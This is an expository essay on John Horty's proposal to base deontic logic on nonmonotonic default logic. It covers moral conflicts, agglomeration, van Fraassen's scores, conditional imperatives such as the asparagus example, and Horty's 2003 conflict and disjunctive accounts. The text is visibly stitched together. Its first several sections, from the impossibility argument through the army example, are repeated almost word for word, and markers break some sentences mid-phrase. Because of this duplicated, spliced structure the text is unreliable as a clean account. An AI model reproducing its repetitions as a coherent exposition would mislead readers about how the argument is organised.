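# John Horty's use of nonmonotonic logic as a foundation for deontic logic and moral dilemmas

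## Why standard deontic logic rules out moral conflicts

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what ought to be. The philosopher John Horty proposed basing it on nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion that earlier premises supported. In *Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic*, Horty (1993) argued that this might suit everyday reasoning about obligations better than the usual approach, which treats "ought" as a kind of necessity. He expected it to handle conflicting and conditional obligations better, and he developed the idea in later papers (1994, 1997, 2003).

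A moral conflict is a situation in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. (Horty's papers of the 1990s say "moral dilemma".) In a common example, described by Jean-Paul Sartre in 1946, a student during the Second World War felt equally bound to fight the Nazis with the Free French forces and to stay at home and care for his mother. Many conflicts are easier to resolve. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and comes upon a serious accident on the way has two obligations but no real doubt about which to honour. According to Goble's long survey, *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, Sartre's case is usually read as one in which neither duty outweighs the other, because service to a country and care for a parent are too unlike to compare.

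### Ideal worlds and the impossibility argument

Modern deontic logic was modeled on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. McNamara's *Deontic Logic* gives the central role to the philosopher G. H. von Wright, whose 1951 work made the subject an active field. Just as a statement is possible when its negation is not necessary, an act is permissible when its negation is not obligatory. The principle that whatever is necessary is true does not carry over to obligation, because people sometimes break their obligations.

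Standard deontic logic deals with that difference by looking only at worlds where nothing goes wrong. As van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, describes the picture, one marks out certain possible worlds as ideal, and O(A), "it ought to be that A", is true exactly if A is true in all of them. The theory also assumes that there is at least one ideal world. Four principles follow almost at once:

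- *Agglomeration*: if A ought to be and B ought to be, then A-and-B ought to be. (If A holds in every ideal world and B does too, so does their conjunction.)
- *Closure under consequence*: whatever follows logically from what ought to be also ought to be.
- *Ought implies can*: nothing impossible ought to be, since an impossible statement is true in no world, and some world is ideal.
- *No contradictory oughts*: O(A) and O(not-A) are never true together.

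Each looks harmless on its own. Someone faces the sharpest kind of conflict when A ought to be the case and not-A also ought to be the case.

1. O(A), by assumption.
2. O(not-A), by assumption.
3. O(A and not-A), from the first two lines by agglomeration.
4. "A and not-A" is impossible, so by "ought implies can" line 3 is false.

The original pair of obligations is therefore contradictory in this logic. So are the obligations of Sartre's student, although "he joins up" and "he stays at home" are not literally each other's negations. By agglomeration he ought to do both, but he can't, so the logic implies that he lacks one of the two obligations.

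Goble presents a second argument for the same result alongside the first. If the student joins up, he does not stay at home. Since he ought to join up, closure (applied to what an act necessitates, and not only to what it logically entails) implies that he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, and the fourth principle forbids him from being obliged both to stay and not to stay. This argument does not use agglomeration, so anyone who wants to allow conflicts between two obligations has to weaken the logic in at least two places, or weaken a principle that both arguments share.

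The philosopher E. J. Lemmon suggested in 1962 giving up the principle that "ought implies can". Given the other rules, this also means giving up the ban on contradictory oughts, so both arguments fail. But a conflict then makes everything obligatory. By line 3 above, a contradiction ought to be. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, and by closure, whatever follows from what ought to be also ought to be. So O(B) holds for any B. The student who ought to join the Free French and ought to stay with his mother also ought to burn down the house. Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

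In the ideal-worlds picture, giving up "ought implies can" means allowing that there may be no ideal worlds. If there are none, every statement is vacuously true in all of them, so everything is obligatory. The logic can then represent the fact that a conflict exists, but it loses all information about what the agent's obligations are. Lemmon's repair is therefore little help to someone who believes in moral conflicts, because that person believes the student has two particular obligations.

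### Why agglomeration cannot simply go

The other obvious principle to reject is agglomeration. Bernard Williams proposed this in 1965, and Ruth Barcan Marcus took up the idea again in 1980. It has some intuitive appeal, since the student ought to join and ought to stay, but nobody has told him to do both.

Weak modal logics in this spirit, like those in Brian Chellas's 1980 textbook *Modal Logic*, keep closure and "ought implies can" but drop agglomeration and the ban on contradictory oughts. Goble lists several equivalent ways to model them. One replaces the single set of ideal worlds with several nonempty sets, each ideal by a different standard. Something ought to be the case if it holds in every world of at least one set. The student fights in every world of one set and stays at home in every world of another, so both obligations are true. No set contains a world where he does both,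 so he has no obligation to do the impossible, and the conflict does not make everything obligatory.

Then comes a case with no conflict in it at all. The laws of a country require a young man to fight in the army or perform alternative national service. His religion or his conscience requires him not to fight. So:

1. He ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service.
2. He ought not to fight in the army.
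3. Therefore he ought to perform alternative service.

Almost anyone would accept this reasoning, and standard deontic logic accounts for it in two steps. Agglomeration joins the premises into "he ought to (fight or serve) and not fight", and closure then yields "he ought to serve". Without agglomeration, the argument fails at the first step. In the picture with several sets of worlds, one set might contain all the worlds where he fights or serves, and another all the worlds where he does not fight. The first set includes worlds where he fights and does not serve, and the second includes worlds where he does neither. Neither set has him serving in every world, so the obligation to serve does not follow.

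Horty used this example against Chellas's weak logics in 1997, and he had used it in a similar way in 1994. It seems to me the most damaging objection anyone has raised to them.

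## Why standard deontic logic rules out moral conflicts

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what ought to be. The philosopher John Horty proposed basing it on nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. In *Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1993), he argued that this might suit everyday reasoning about obligations better than the usual approach, which treats "ought" as a kind of necessity. He expected it to handle conflicting and conditional obligations better, and he developed the idea in papers published in 1994, 1997 and 2003.

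A moral conflict, which Horty's papers of the 1990s call a "moral dilemma", is a situation in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. In a well-known example that Jean-Paul Sartre described in 1946, a student during the Second World War felt that he had to join the Free French forces and fight the Nazis, and felt just as strongly that he had to stay at home and care for his mother. Many conflicts are easier than this one. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and who comes upon a serious accident on the way, has two obligations but no real doubt about which to honour. According to Goble's survey of the problem, *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, philosophers usually read Sartre's case as one in which neither duty outweighs the other, because the two are too unlike to compare.

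### Ideal worlds and the impossibility argument

Modern deontic logic is modeled on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, gives the central early role to G. H. von Wright, whose 1951 work launched the subject as an active field. An act is permissible when its negation is not obligatory, just as a statement is possible when its negation is not necessary. Whatever is necessary is true, but this principle does not carry over to obligation, because people can fail to do what they are obliged to do.

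Standard deontic logic allows for that difference by looking only at worlds where everything is as it should be. As van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, describes the picture, one marks out certain possible worlds as ideal, and O(A), "it ought to be that A", is true exactly if A is true in all of them. The theory also assumes that there is at least one ideal world. Four principles follow almost at once:

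- *Agglomeration*: if A ought to be and B ought to be, then A-and-B ought to be. (If A holds in every ideal world and B does too, so does their conjunction.)
- *Closure under consequence*: whatever follows logically from what ought to be also ought to be.
- *Ought implies can*: nothing impossible ought to be, since an impossible statement is true in no world, and some world is ideal.
- *No contradictory oughts*: O(A) and O(not-A) are never true together.

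Now suppose that someone faces the sharpest kind of conflict, where A ought to be and its negation ought to be as well.

1. O(A), by assumption.
2. O(not-A), by assumption.
3. O(A and not-A), from the first two lines by agglomeration.
4. "A and not-A" is impossible, so by "ought implies can" line 3 is false.

The logic therefore treats the original pair of obligations as contradictory. The same applies to Sartre's student, although "he joins up" and "he stays at home" are not negations of each other. By agglomeration he ought to do both, but he can't, so the logic implies that he does not have both obligations.

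Alongside the first argument, Goble presents a second that reaches the same conclusion without using agglomeration. If the student joins up, he does not stay at home. Since he ought to join up, it follows by closure (extended to cover what an act makes unavoidable as well as what it logically entails) that he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, and the fourth principle rules out having both obligations. Anyone who wants to allow for conflicts has to reject some part of each argument.

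The philosopher E. J. Lemmon suggested in 1962 that "ought implies can" was the principle to drop. Given agglomeration and closure, dropping it means also dropping the ban on contradictory oughts, so both arguments fail. But line 3 above then stands, and a contradiction ought to be the case. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so by closure O(B) holds for any B. If the student ought to join the Free French and ought to stay with his mother, he also ought to burn down the house. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

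On the ideal-worlds picture, giving up "ought implies can" means allowing that there may be no ideal worlds. If there are none, every statement is trivially true in all of them, just as every unicorn is grey because there are no unicorns, and so everything is obligatory. Someone who believes in moral conflicts believes that the student has two particular obligations, and needs a logic in which he can have those two without having every other possible obligation as well.

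### Why agglomeration cannot simply go

The other obvious principle to reject is agglomeration. Bernard Williams proposed this in 1965, and Ruth Barcan Marcus took up the idea again in 1980. It has some intuitive appeal, since the student ought to join and ought to stay, but nobody has told him to do both.

Weak modal logics of the kind Brian Chellas treated in his 1980 textbook *Modal Logic* keep closure and "ought implies can" but drop agglomeration and the ban on contradictory oughts. One of several equivalent models that Goble lists replaces the single set of ideal worlds with several nonempty sets, each ideal by a different standard. A statement ought to be true if it is true in every world of at least one set. For the student, one set contains worlds where he fights and another contains worlds where he stays at home, so he has both obligations. No set contains a world where he does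 both, so he has no obligation to do the impossible, and the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory.

Then comes a case with no conflict in it at all. The laws of a country require a man to fight in the army or perform alternative national service. His religion or his conscience requires him not to fight. So:

1. He ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service.
2. He ought not to fight in the army.
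3. Therefore he ought to perform alternative service.

Almost anyone would accept this reasoning, and standard deontic logic accounts for it in two steps. Agglomeration joins the premises into "he ought to (fight or serve) and not fight", and closure then yields "he ought to serve". Without agglomeration, the obligation to serve does not follow. Suppose, in the picture with several sets of worlds, that one set contains all the worlds where he fights or serves, and another contains all the worlds where he does not fight. The first set includes worlds where he fights and does not serve, and the second includes worlds where he does neither, so "he serves" does not hold throughout either set.

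Horty used this point in 1997 against Chellas's weak modal logics, which avoid explosion but don't allow an inference that any guide to action should allow.

Adding the army argument to the weak logic as a rule, so that O(A or B) and O(not-A) imply O(B), would again make everything obligatory whenever obligations conflict. Suppose O(A) and O(not-A). Since "A" entails "A or B", closure turns O(A) into O(A or B) for any B. The new rule then combines O(A or B) with O(not-A) to yield O(B). Letting obligations agglomerate only when they are compatible does not help either. Nair's *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s* shows this with a parallel argument about reasons, in which a reason to meet Sam for a drink and a reason not to meet him produce, by a few innocent-looking steps, a reason to torture a kitten.

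Another way out is to deny that the two premises use the same "ought". The law imposes one obligation and conscience another, and if each has its own operator, a clash between them is not a contradiction. Goble uses the army example against this proposal too. The law does not require the man to perform alternative service, because fighting would also satisfy the law, and his conscience does not require it either. The conclusion that he ought to perform it therefore needs a common "ought" that draws on both sources, and conflicts can arise within that common "ought".

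So the logic has to combine obligations in the army case but not in the student's, and no rule based only on the form of the ought statements seems able to distinguish the two cases.

### Van Fraassen's scores

Bas van Fraassen's 1973 paper *Values and the Heart's Command* attacked the assumption that moral conflicts are impossible. The logic of conditional obligation that van Fraassen had published only a year earlier still had an axiom that ruled out contradictory oughts under the same condition. The 1973 paper sketched an alternative that allows conflicts. Its reasoning starts from imperatives, which are commands or demands in force, whatever their source, rather than from ought statements.

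In the simplest version, B ought to be true if a single imperative cannot be fulfilled unless B is true. This allows conflicts but fails in the army case, because neither "fight or serve" nor "do not fight" requires alternative service on its own. Van Fraassen recognized this problem, which he credited to Robert Stalnaker, and responded by considering how many of the imperatives a situation can satisfy together.

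A valuation assigns truth or falsity to every basic statement, and its *score* is the set of imperatives it satisfies. One score exceeds another when it contains everything in the other and something more. B ought to be if some valuation in which B is true has a score that no valuation in which B is false equals or exceeds.

The army example has two basic statements, F ("he fights") and S ("he serves"), and so four valuations. Its two imperatives are !(F or S) and !(not-F).

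| He fights (F) | He serves (S) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | { !(F or S) } |
| true | false | { !(F or S) } |
| false | true | { !(F or S), !(not-F) } |
| false | false | { !(not-F) } |

In the third row, S is true and he satisfies both imperatives. S is false in the second and fourth rows, which each have only one imperative in their score. Neither score equals or exceeds the third row's, so he ought to serve, or O(S). The same row shows that he ought not to fight. He has no obligation to fight, because the rows where F is true score only { !(F or S) }, while the third row, where F is false, scores both that imperative and the other one.

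For Sartre's student the imperatives are "join" and "stay", and no possible valuation makes both true. Joining has the score { join } and staying has the score { stay }. Neither set contains the other, so he ought to join and he ought to stay. It is not the case that he ought to do both, because doing both is impossible. He also has no obligation to burn down the house, since for every valuation in which he burns it down there is another that differs only in that he leaves it standing, and it satisfies the same imperatives.

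Scores are sets, compared by inclusion. Neither the score for joining nor the score for staying includes the other, so both obligations hold. If scores were counts of imperatives, joining and staying would tie at one each, every valuation with one would have an equal among those with the other, and both obligations would vanish. The definition does not account for importance, however. It would treat the trivial promise and the accident the same way as the student's two duties, yielding two obligations with neither taking priority.

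The account also explains why every attempt to turn the army argument into a rule failed. If the only imperatives are !(A) and !(not-A), then O(A or B) and O(not-A) both hold, but O(B) does not, because neither imperative concerns B. If the imperatives are instead !(A or B) and !(not-A), the same two ought statements hold, and so does O(B). In this second case the disjunction is itself commanded, and the man can obey both imperatives. In the first case the disjunction follows only from !(A), which he cannot obey together with !(not-A). The two cases differ in their imperatives, so they cannot be told apart from O(A or B) and O(not-A) alone.

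### Default logic

Van Fraassen had a definition but little general theory around it. Horty found such a theory in default logic, into which he could translate van Fraassen's definition. Raymond Reiter had published default logic in 1980 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as an account of reasoning with rules that have exceptions.

In the stock example, someone who learns that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, because birds generally fly, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic cannot represent this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Reiter's logic adds defaults to the ordinary facts. A default consists of a premise, a statement that must be consistent with what one accepts, and a conclusion. In a *normal* default, that statement is the same as the conclusion, as in "If Tweety is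 a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies, conclude that Tweety flies." This default applies when we know only that Tweety is a bird. If we add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the consistency test fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

An *extension* is a complete, coherent set of conclusions that the facts and defaults support. Reiter's definition refers back to the set being defined. A set E is an extension if it is the smallest set that contains the facts, all its own logical consequences, and the conclusion of every default whose premise it includes and whose consistency condition E does not contradict. If there are finitely many defaults and all are normal, we can build an extension step by step. We start with the facts and their consequences, then pick a default whose premise is already in the set and whose conclusion is consistent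 with it. We add that conclusion and its consequences, and repeat until no default can add anything new.

The order in which defaults are applied can matter. Suppose that "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are both defaults, or rules with exceptions, and that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin. Whichever default is applied first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety does not. Most people would say that the penguin default should take precedence because it is more specific, but the plain form of Reiter's logic does not give it priority.

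A *credulous* reasoner accepts the conclusions of one extension, while a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only those shared by all of them, and so draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. Caution has an obvious appeal for beliefs, since Tweety either flies or does not, and at least one of the extensions is wrong about it. But if one extension supports "the student ought to join" and another supports "the student ought to stay", the two together may correctly describe his predicament. The sceptical policy would accept neither. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, points out that this policy leaves a body of oughts with no moral conflicts in it.

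## Horty treats obligations as defaults, 1993 to 1997

Horty adopted the credulous policy, using each default to represent an imperative, and developed the idea in three papers. "Moral Dilemmas and Nonmonotonic Logic" appeared in 1994, but a preliminary version dates from a 1991 workshop on deontic logic in computer science. It starts from van Fraassen's 1973 paper and is mostly about conflicts. "Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic" makes the general case for readers in mathematics and artificial intelligence, and gives equal attention to conditional and conflicting obligations. "Nonmonotonic Foundations for Deontic Logic" is the opening chapter of Nute's *Defeasible Deontic Logic* (1997) and presents the proposal to specialists in normative reasoning.

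### From imperatives to oughts

The translation into default logic is short:

1. Start with a set of unconditional imperatives, each of the form !(B).
2. Replace each !(B) with a default that has no premise and has B as its conclusion: "if it is consistent to suppose B, conclude B".
3. Add no facts, and work out the extensions.
4. B ought to be if at least one extension contains B.

The word "ought" appears only in the last step. An extension describes how things would be if the agent obeyed as many of the imperatives as anyone could obey together, so it contains "he stays at home" rather than "he ought to stay at home".

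In the army example, the defaults yield "he fights or serves" and "he does not fight". These are consistent, so there is one extension. It contains both statements and everything that follows from them, including "he serves", so he ought to serve. Unlike the weak modal logics, default logic has to combine the two premises, because an extension leaves out an imperative only when that imperative contradicts what the extension already contains.

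Horty proved that this translation and van Fraassen's definition yield the same obligations for any set of imperatives. Both amount to the rule that B ought to be the case if some *maximal consistent subset* of the imperatives' contents entails B. A maximal consistent subset of a set of statements is a consistent subset that becomes inconsistent if any other member of the set is added.

This holds for default logic because none of the defaults has a premise, so only inconsistency can stop one from applying. Someone building an extension keeps adding the defaults' contents until each one left out contradicts those already added. The added contents then form a maximal consistent subset, and applying the defaults of any such subset first produces that subset.

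The argument for van Fraassen's scores is slightly longer. Suppose that a maximal consistent subset entails B. A valuation that makes the whole subset true satisfies no other imperatives, since adding another would make the subset inconsistent. Any valuation whose score equals or exceeds that one also makes the whole subset true, and therefore makes B true. So no valuation in which B is false has a score that equals or exceeds it, and B ought to be. Conversely, suppose that B is true in some valuation whose score is not equaled or exceeded by any valuation in which B is false. That score can be extended to a maximal consistent subset. Every valuation that satisfies the extended set has a score that equals or exceeds the original, so B is true in all of them, and the extended set entails B.

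### Some extension or every extension

The imperatives !(A) and !(not-A) conflict, and a third, !(C), is unrelated to them. Together, the three have two extensions, one built from A and C and the other from not-A and C.

| Statement | In some extension | In every extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| not-A | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes |
| A and C | yes | no |
| A and not-A | no | no |
| B | no | no |

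On Horty's reading, the middle column lists what ought to be. It includes both sides of the conflict but not their impossible conjunction. Nothing supports B, so there is no explosion.

If B ought to be only when every extension contains it, the conflicting oughts disappear and only C remains. Sartre's student still ought to either join or stay, because one of his extensions contains "he joins" and the other "he stays", so both contain "he joins or he stays". Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, calls this a disjunctive solution. It is reasonable advice for someone who has to act, but it does not represent the student as having two obligations that he cannot both meet.

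The two readings also respond differently to new imperatives. On the every-extension reading, !(A) alone gives O(A), and adding !(not-A) removes it. On Horty's reading, a new unconditional imperative never removes an ought, because each old maximal consistent subset either stays the same or grows, and so still entails everything it did before. The part of the theory that matches van Fraassen is therefore monotonic in this respect, and new imperatives can cancel old oughts only when conditional imperatives are allowed.

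Agglomeration, the inference from two separate obligations to an obligation to do both, holds only in some cases. Suppose one friend tells you to come to Paris and bring wine, and another tells you to come to London that same evening and bring a cake. You ought to bring wine and you ought to bring a cake, but it doesn't follow that you ought to bring both, even though you could easily carry both. No extension includes bringing both, because each belongs to a different trip.

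### Why conditions need separate treatment

Most real obligations depend on circumstances, but van Fraassen had little to offer on obligations of this kind. Hansen quotes his remark about whatever laws might govern conditional imperatives: "I can only profess ignorance of them."

Hansen shows that treating "if A, do B" as an unconditional command to make the statement "if A then B" true gives the wrong results. Suppose you are to wear your best suit if it does not rain and a raincoat if it does, but your suit is at the laundry. Since you can't wear the suit, the first conditional is true only if it rains, and if it rains, the second conditional requires the raincoat. It follows that you ought to wear a raincoat whatever the weather, just because your suit is unavailable.

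The shortcut does no better with the example of table manners that Horty made well known. (The bibliography of the 1994 paper includes *Miss Manners' Guide to Excruciatingly Correct Behavior*.) *An adaptive logic framework* lists its three norms:

- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers.

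If the third norm requires only that the conditional "if you are served asparagus, you eat with your fingers" be true, then that conditional and the ban on eating with your fingers together entail that you are not served asparagus. It would follow that you ought not to be served any.

Horty therefore kept the condition apart from the content, as in !(B/A), and let the imperative bear on what the agent ought to do only when the facts establish A. This blocks the inference from a missing suit to rain, but it doesn't resolve the asparagus case. Once the asparagus arrives, the general ban and the special rule both apply, and they contradict each other. Plain default logic produces two extensions, just as it does for Tweety the penguin, and under the credulous policy these amount to a moral conflict. But there is no moral conflict in this case, because the special rule overrides the general one.

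### Triggering and overriding

The remedy is to let more specific imperatives override more general ones. Let W be the facts. They *trigger* !(B/A) if W entails A. As for overriding, van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, gives a compact version of the test. An imperative !(D/C) overrides !(B/A) in these circumstances if:

- the facts trigger !(D/C);
- C entails A, but A does not entail C, so that C is strictly more specific;
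- B and D contradict each other.

An extension is now a set E made up of the facts, the contents of certain imperatives, and everything that follows from these. The imperatives are exactly those that the facts trigger, that no other imperative overrides, and whose contents E does not contradict. Like Reiter's definition, this one uses E to define E. If the facts are consistent, an equivalent method is to take the triggered imperatives that nothing overrides and add their contents to the facts until no more can be added consistently. O(B/A), "given A, B ought to be", is true if some extension contains B when A is the only fact.

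Before the food arrives, the facts trigger the ban on eating with your fingers and the napkin rule, since neither has a condition. The only extension contains both. When the asparagus arrives, the facts trigger all three imperatives. The asparagus rule conflicts with the ban and overrides it, because "you are served asparagus" is more specific than no condition. The napkin rule conflicts with neither, so it still applies. There is again only one extension, in which you eat with your fingers and have a napkin on your lap.

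On Horty's account, a general obligation carries over to special circumstances until something interferes with it, so the diner with asparagus still has a duty about napkins. A logic could also accommodate the asparagus by never letting obligations carry over in this way, and van der Torre notes that logics of conditional obligation typically lack that inference. But such a logic doesn't imply that the diner has any duty about napkins, and a general rule gives hardly any guidance in it, because actual circumstances are always special in some way.

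Genuine conflicts remain possible. Suppose you ought to visit your brother if he is in hospital, you ought to stay at work if the office floods, and both happen on the same afternoon. Neither condition entails the other, so neither imperative overrides the other, and you have two extensions and two obligations. The same happens when you have made a trivial promise to meet a friend and come upon a road accident. Neither condition is more specific than the other, so the theory represents an easy case as a hard one. Specificity does not measure importance, and Horty introduced explicit priorities in 2003.

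Van der Torre describes his version of the test as simplified. It compares imperatives one pair at a time, so two of them cannot jointly override a third. It also ignores background knowledge. "You are served asparagus" does not logically entail "you are served a vegetable", so a rule about asparagus would not override a rule about vegetables unless the conditions stated that asparagus is a vegetable.

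It is harder to say what should happen when the overriding rule itself fails. Van der Torre discusses the default that penguins do not fly and live in the Southern Hemisphere. For a penguin in a northern zoo, that default as a whole is false. Some logics then reinstate the default that birds fly, and others do not. Reinstating it looks absurd here, since the animal is still a penguin. But suppose one rule requires asparagus to be eaten with the fingers *and* with the napkin tucked into the collar, and a still more specific rule forbids tucked napkins at formal dinners. It is much less clear whether the original ban on eating with the fingers then applies to asparagus at a formal dinner. Horty knew how unsettled such questions were, having co-written "A Clash of Intuitions", a 1987 paper on the state of the field. In the 1994 paper he remarks that the problems of conditional oughts parallel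 those of handling exceptions in nonmonotonic logic. Deontic logic can therefore use some of that field's existing tools, but it also inherits some of its unsolved problems.

Including the facts in every extension also has the drawback that the facts themselves become obligatory. Suppose the imperative is "if you hit someone, apologize", and you have hit someone. The extension correctly contains the apology, but it also contains the blow, so given that you hit someone, you ought to have hit them. Hansen considers this objection to definitions of this type and thinks it is much weaker once we distinguish imperatives from ought statements. No imperative requires the blow, and the ought statement describes only what is true if, in the supposed situation, you do everything required of you. This reading is coherent, but it differs considerably from what people mean when they tell someone he ought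 to have done something.

### Obligations that depend on other obligations

In Reiter's logic, the conclusion of one default can serve as the premise of another. Horty's conditional imperatives do not chain in this way, because each applies only if the facts alone entail its condition. In Roderick Chisholm's standard test case, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. Once it is settled whether he will go, Horty's definition gives the right answer in both cases. While the matter is open, it yields only that he ought to go. It does not yield that he ought to tell them, although a man who means to do his duty would presumably want to do so before he sets out.

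Logicians disagree about whether this is a defect. Deontic detachment is the inference from "A ought to be" and "if A, B ought to be" to "B ought to be". Hansen reports that David Makinson defends it while Sven Ove Hansson rejects it. Hansen gives an example that makes the rejection understandable. An employee's job requires her to invent new methods, and if she invents some, she ought to apply for a bonus. By deontic detachment, she ought to apply for the bonus even if she never invents anything. Defenders reply that she ought to invent *and* apply, and that the second half only sounds odd when quoted alone, just as "you ought to jump" sounds odd when the full advice was to put on your parachute and jump.

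The theory also doesn't support reasoning by cases. Suppose you ought to ring home if your mother has called, and ought to ring home if your father has called. You know that one of them called, but not which. Clearly you should ring home, but the facts entail neither condition, so they trigger neither imperative. Reiter's logic has the same weakness, and the 1993 paper cites work on "disjunctive defaults" that was meant to fix it.

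One possible repair is to go through every complete way of filling in the facts and ask what the agent ought to do in each. But Hansen proves that if one also uses the filled-in facts to work out what the imperatives require, every conditional imperative behaves exactly like a command to make an "if ... then" statement true, which brings back the raincoat problem. A theory of this kind therefore has to give up a way people naturally reason about their duties.

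### Closer to practical deliberation

Horty closed the 1994 paper with a wider reason for joining deontic logic to nonmonotonic logic. Ethicists often complain that deontic logic is too abstract and remote from the problems people face when they deliberate. He conceded that practically minded researchers in artificial intelligence make much the same complaint about nonmonotonic logic, but he thought people in that field take it seriously. They want an account of commonsense reasoning that connects plans and actions with goals and beliefs that an agent may have to revise, and they had tried out at least some of their theories in realistic situations. Horty suggested that a deontic logic built on such work might in time become part of a fuller account of practical deliberation. The translation theorem and the treatment of the asparagus example do not depend on this suggestion.

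Nute's volume had similar aims on a larger scale. Its contributors applied nonmonotonic logic to normative reasoning to resolve the paradoxes of deontic logic and to better handle prima facie obligations, conditional obligations and priorities among norms. One chapter covers legal rules. In their introduction, Nute and Xiaochang Yu hoped that logics of this kind would attract moral philosophers and jurists, whom they called "the natural clients of the deontic logician". In *On Prima Facie Obligations and Nonmonotonicity*, Hurtig (2007) quotes the passage and agrees that such a logic may help with the paradoxes.

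## Two logics for conflicting obligations, 2003

Horty presented the proposal to moral philosophers in "Reasoning with Moral Conflicts", published in *Noûs* in 2003. Many of them already dealt with moral conflicts without a new logic, by distinguishing two kinds of ought. A *prima facie* ought is a moral reason or imperative that others can outweigh. An *all things considered* ought is what ought to be once every relevant prima facie ought is taken into account. On this view, prima facie oughts often conflict but all things considered oughts never do, and standard deontic logic applies only to the second kind.

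The distinction comes from W. D. Ross, who apologized for the term "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be wrong. He meant "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation", as quoted in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (Pietroski 1993). A promise to meet a friend for lunch gives you a real reason to go, even when you ought to do something else.

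Horty accepts the distinction. He asks how one gets from the first kind of ought to the second, and whether anything in that step rules out conflicts among the resulting oughts.

### Which oughts are binding

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning. Given the promise, you have a prima facie ought to go to lunch, and given the drowning child, you have a prima facie ought to attempt a rescue. In the notation of the earlier papers, these are !(lunch/promise) and !(rescue/child drowning). Neither ought is more specific than the other, so Horty adds an ordering of importance that ranks the rescue above the lunch.

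He then sorts the prima facie oughts in three steps:

1. As before, the facts *trigger* an ought if they entail its condition.
2. One triggered ought *defeats* another if it is more important and the facts make it impossible to fulfil both.
3. An ought is *binding* if the facts trigger it and nothing defeats it.

Before you see the child, the facts trigger only the lunch ought, so it is binding. Once you see the child, they trigger both oughts. You can't fulfill both, and the rescue matters more, so only the rescue ought is binding. A more important ought defeats a less important one only when the two conflict. If a lifeguard were already in the water and you only had to shout directions on your way past, the two oughts would not conflict and both would bind.

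Horty requires the ordering to be transitive, and no ought can be more important than itself. But he does not require every pair of oughts to be ranked. Some are equally important, like two promises of the same kind to two people. Others may be too different to compare, like the duties of Sartre's student. In both cases the ordering leaves the pair unranked, and neither ought defeats the other.

An opponent could insist that there is always a winner, even if we sometimes can't tell which it is. Goble attributes a view like this to Terrance McConnell, and objects that it just repeats the original denial of moral conflicts. It would not even remove all of them under Horty's test, which compares oughts in pairs. Suppose you have promised to visit three cities and have time for any two. No two of the promises conflict, so none defeats another, however you rank them. All three are binding and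 you cannot keep them all. (Horty later changed the treatment of priorities.)

### Dinner with the twins

You have carelessly promised each of two identical twins a private dinner this evening. The promises are equally important, so both are binding, but you can keep only one. What ought you to do, all things considered?

Horty gives two answers, each with its own logic. Both start from the maximal consistent subsets of what the binding oughts require, where "consistent" means possible given the facts.

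- On the *conflict account*, a statement ought to be if **some** maximal consistent subset entails it.
- On the *disjunctive account*, a statement ought to be only if **each** maximal consistent subset entails it.

The twins case produces two such subsets, {dine with the first} and {dine with the second}. Each promise follows from one of them, so on the conflict account you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second. On the disjunctive account you have neither obligation. But "you dine with the first twin or the second" follows from both subsets, so you ought to dine with at least one of them and can't stay at home. Neither account says that you ought to dine with both.

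The conflict account applies van Fraassen's rule to the binding oughts. It differs most clearly from the disjunctive account at the end of the evening, after you have dined with, say, the first twin. On the disjunctive account you have done everything you ought to have done, while on the conflict account you have failed to do something you ought to have done, and would have failed whichever twin you had chosen.

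The two logics agree when the binding oughts are consistent. There is then only one maximal consistent subset, which contains everything the oughts require, so "some" and "each" are equivalent. In this case, both accounts give the same results as standard deontic logic would if the ideal worlds were those where you fulfil every binding ought, so agglomeration and closure both hold. A philosopher who thinks that conflicts are rare can therefore expect either account to match the standard theory nearly all the time.

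Both accounts are also nonmonotonic. When the promise is the only consideration, each implies that you ought to go to lunch, but neither implies this once the child appears. On the disjunctive account, as on the every-extension reading of the 1990s theory, you also no longer have an obligation to the first twin once you have promised the second.

Finally, neither account makes a contradiction obligatory, because a consistent set entails no contradiction. Nor does either make obligatory anything the facts rule out. Pietroski describes a man, Manny, who promises to repair the school bus although he knows nothing about engines. Pietroski thinks that Manny still has a prima facie obligation to repair it, since otherwise he would be excused too easily. Horty's definitions can accommodate this. The promise triggers an ought, but its content belongs to no consistent subset, so Manny has no all-things-considered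 obligation to repair the bus.

### What the disjunctive view was missing

David Brink defended the disjunctive answer before Horty's paper, in *Moral conflict and its structure* (1994). He held that in an insoluble conflict the agent's only obligation is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations. But this obligation does not follow from the definition that goes with his view, on which an all things considered ought is a prima facie ought that outweighs all its competitors. In the case of the twins, neither promise outweighs the other, and "dine with one or the other" is not a prima facie ought, because you promised nobody that. So nothing meets the definition, and you have no all things considered obligation.

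An obvious repair is to let prima facie oughts obey closure, so that a reason to dine with the first twin is also a reason to dine with one twin or the other. The disjunction is then on the list, and it passes because nothing on the list competes with it. Goble, who examines definitions of this kind independently of Horty, finds that the repair works for simple cases but fails for slightly larger ones.

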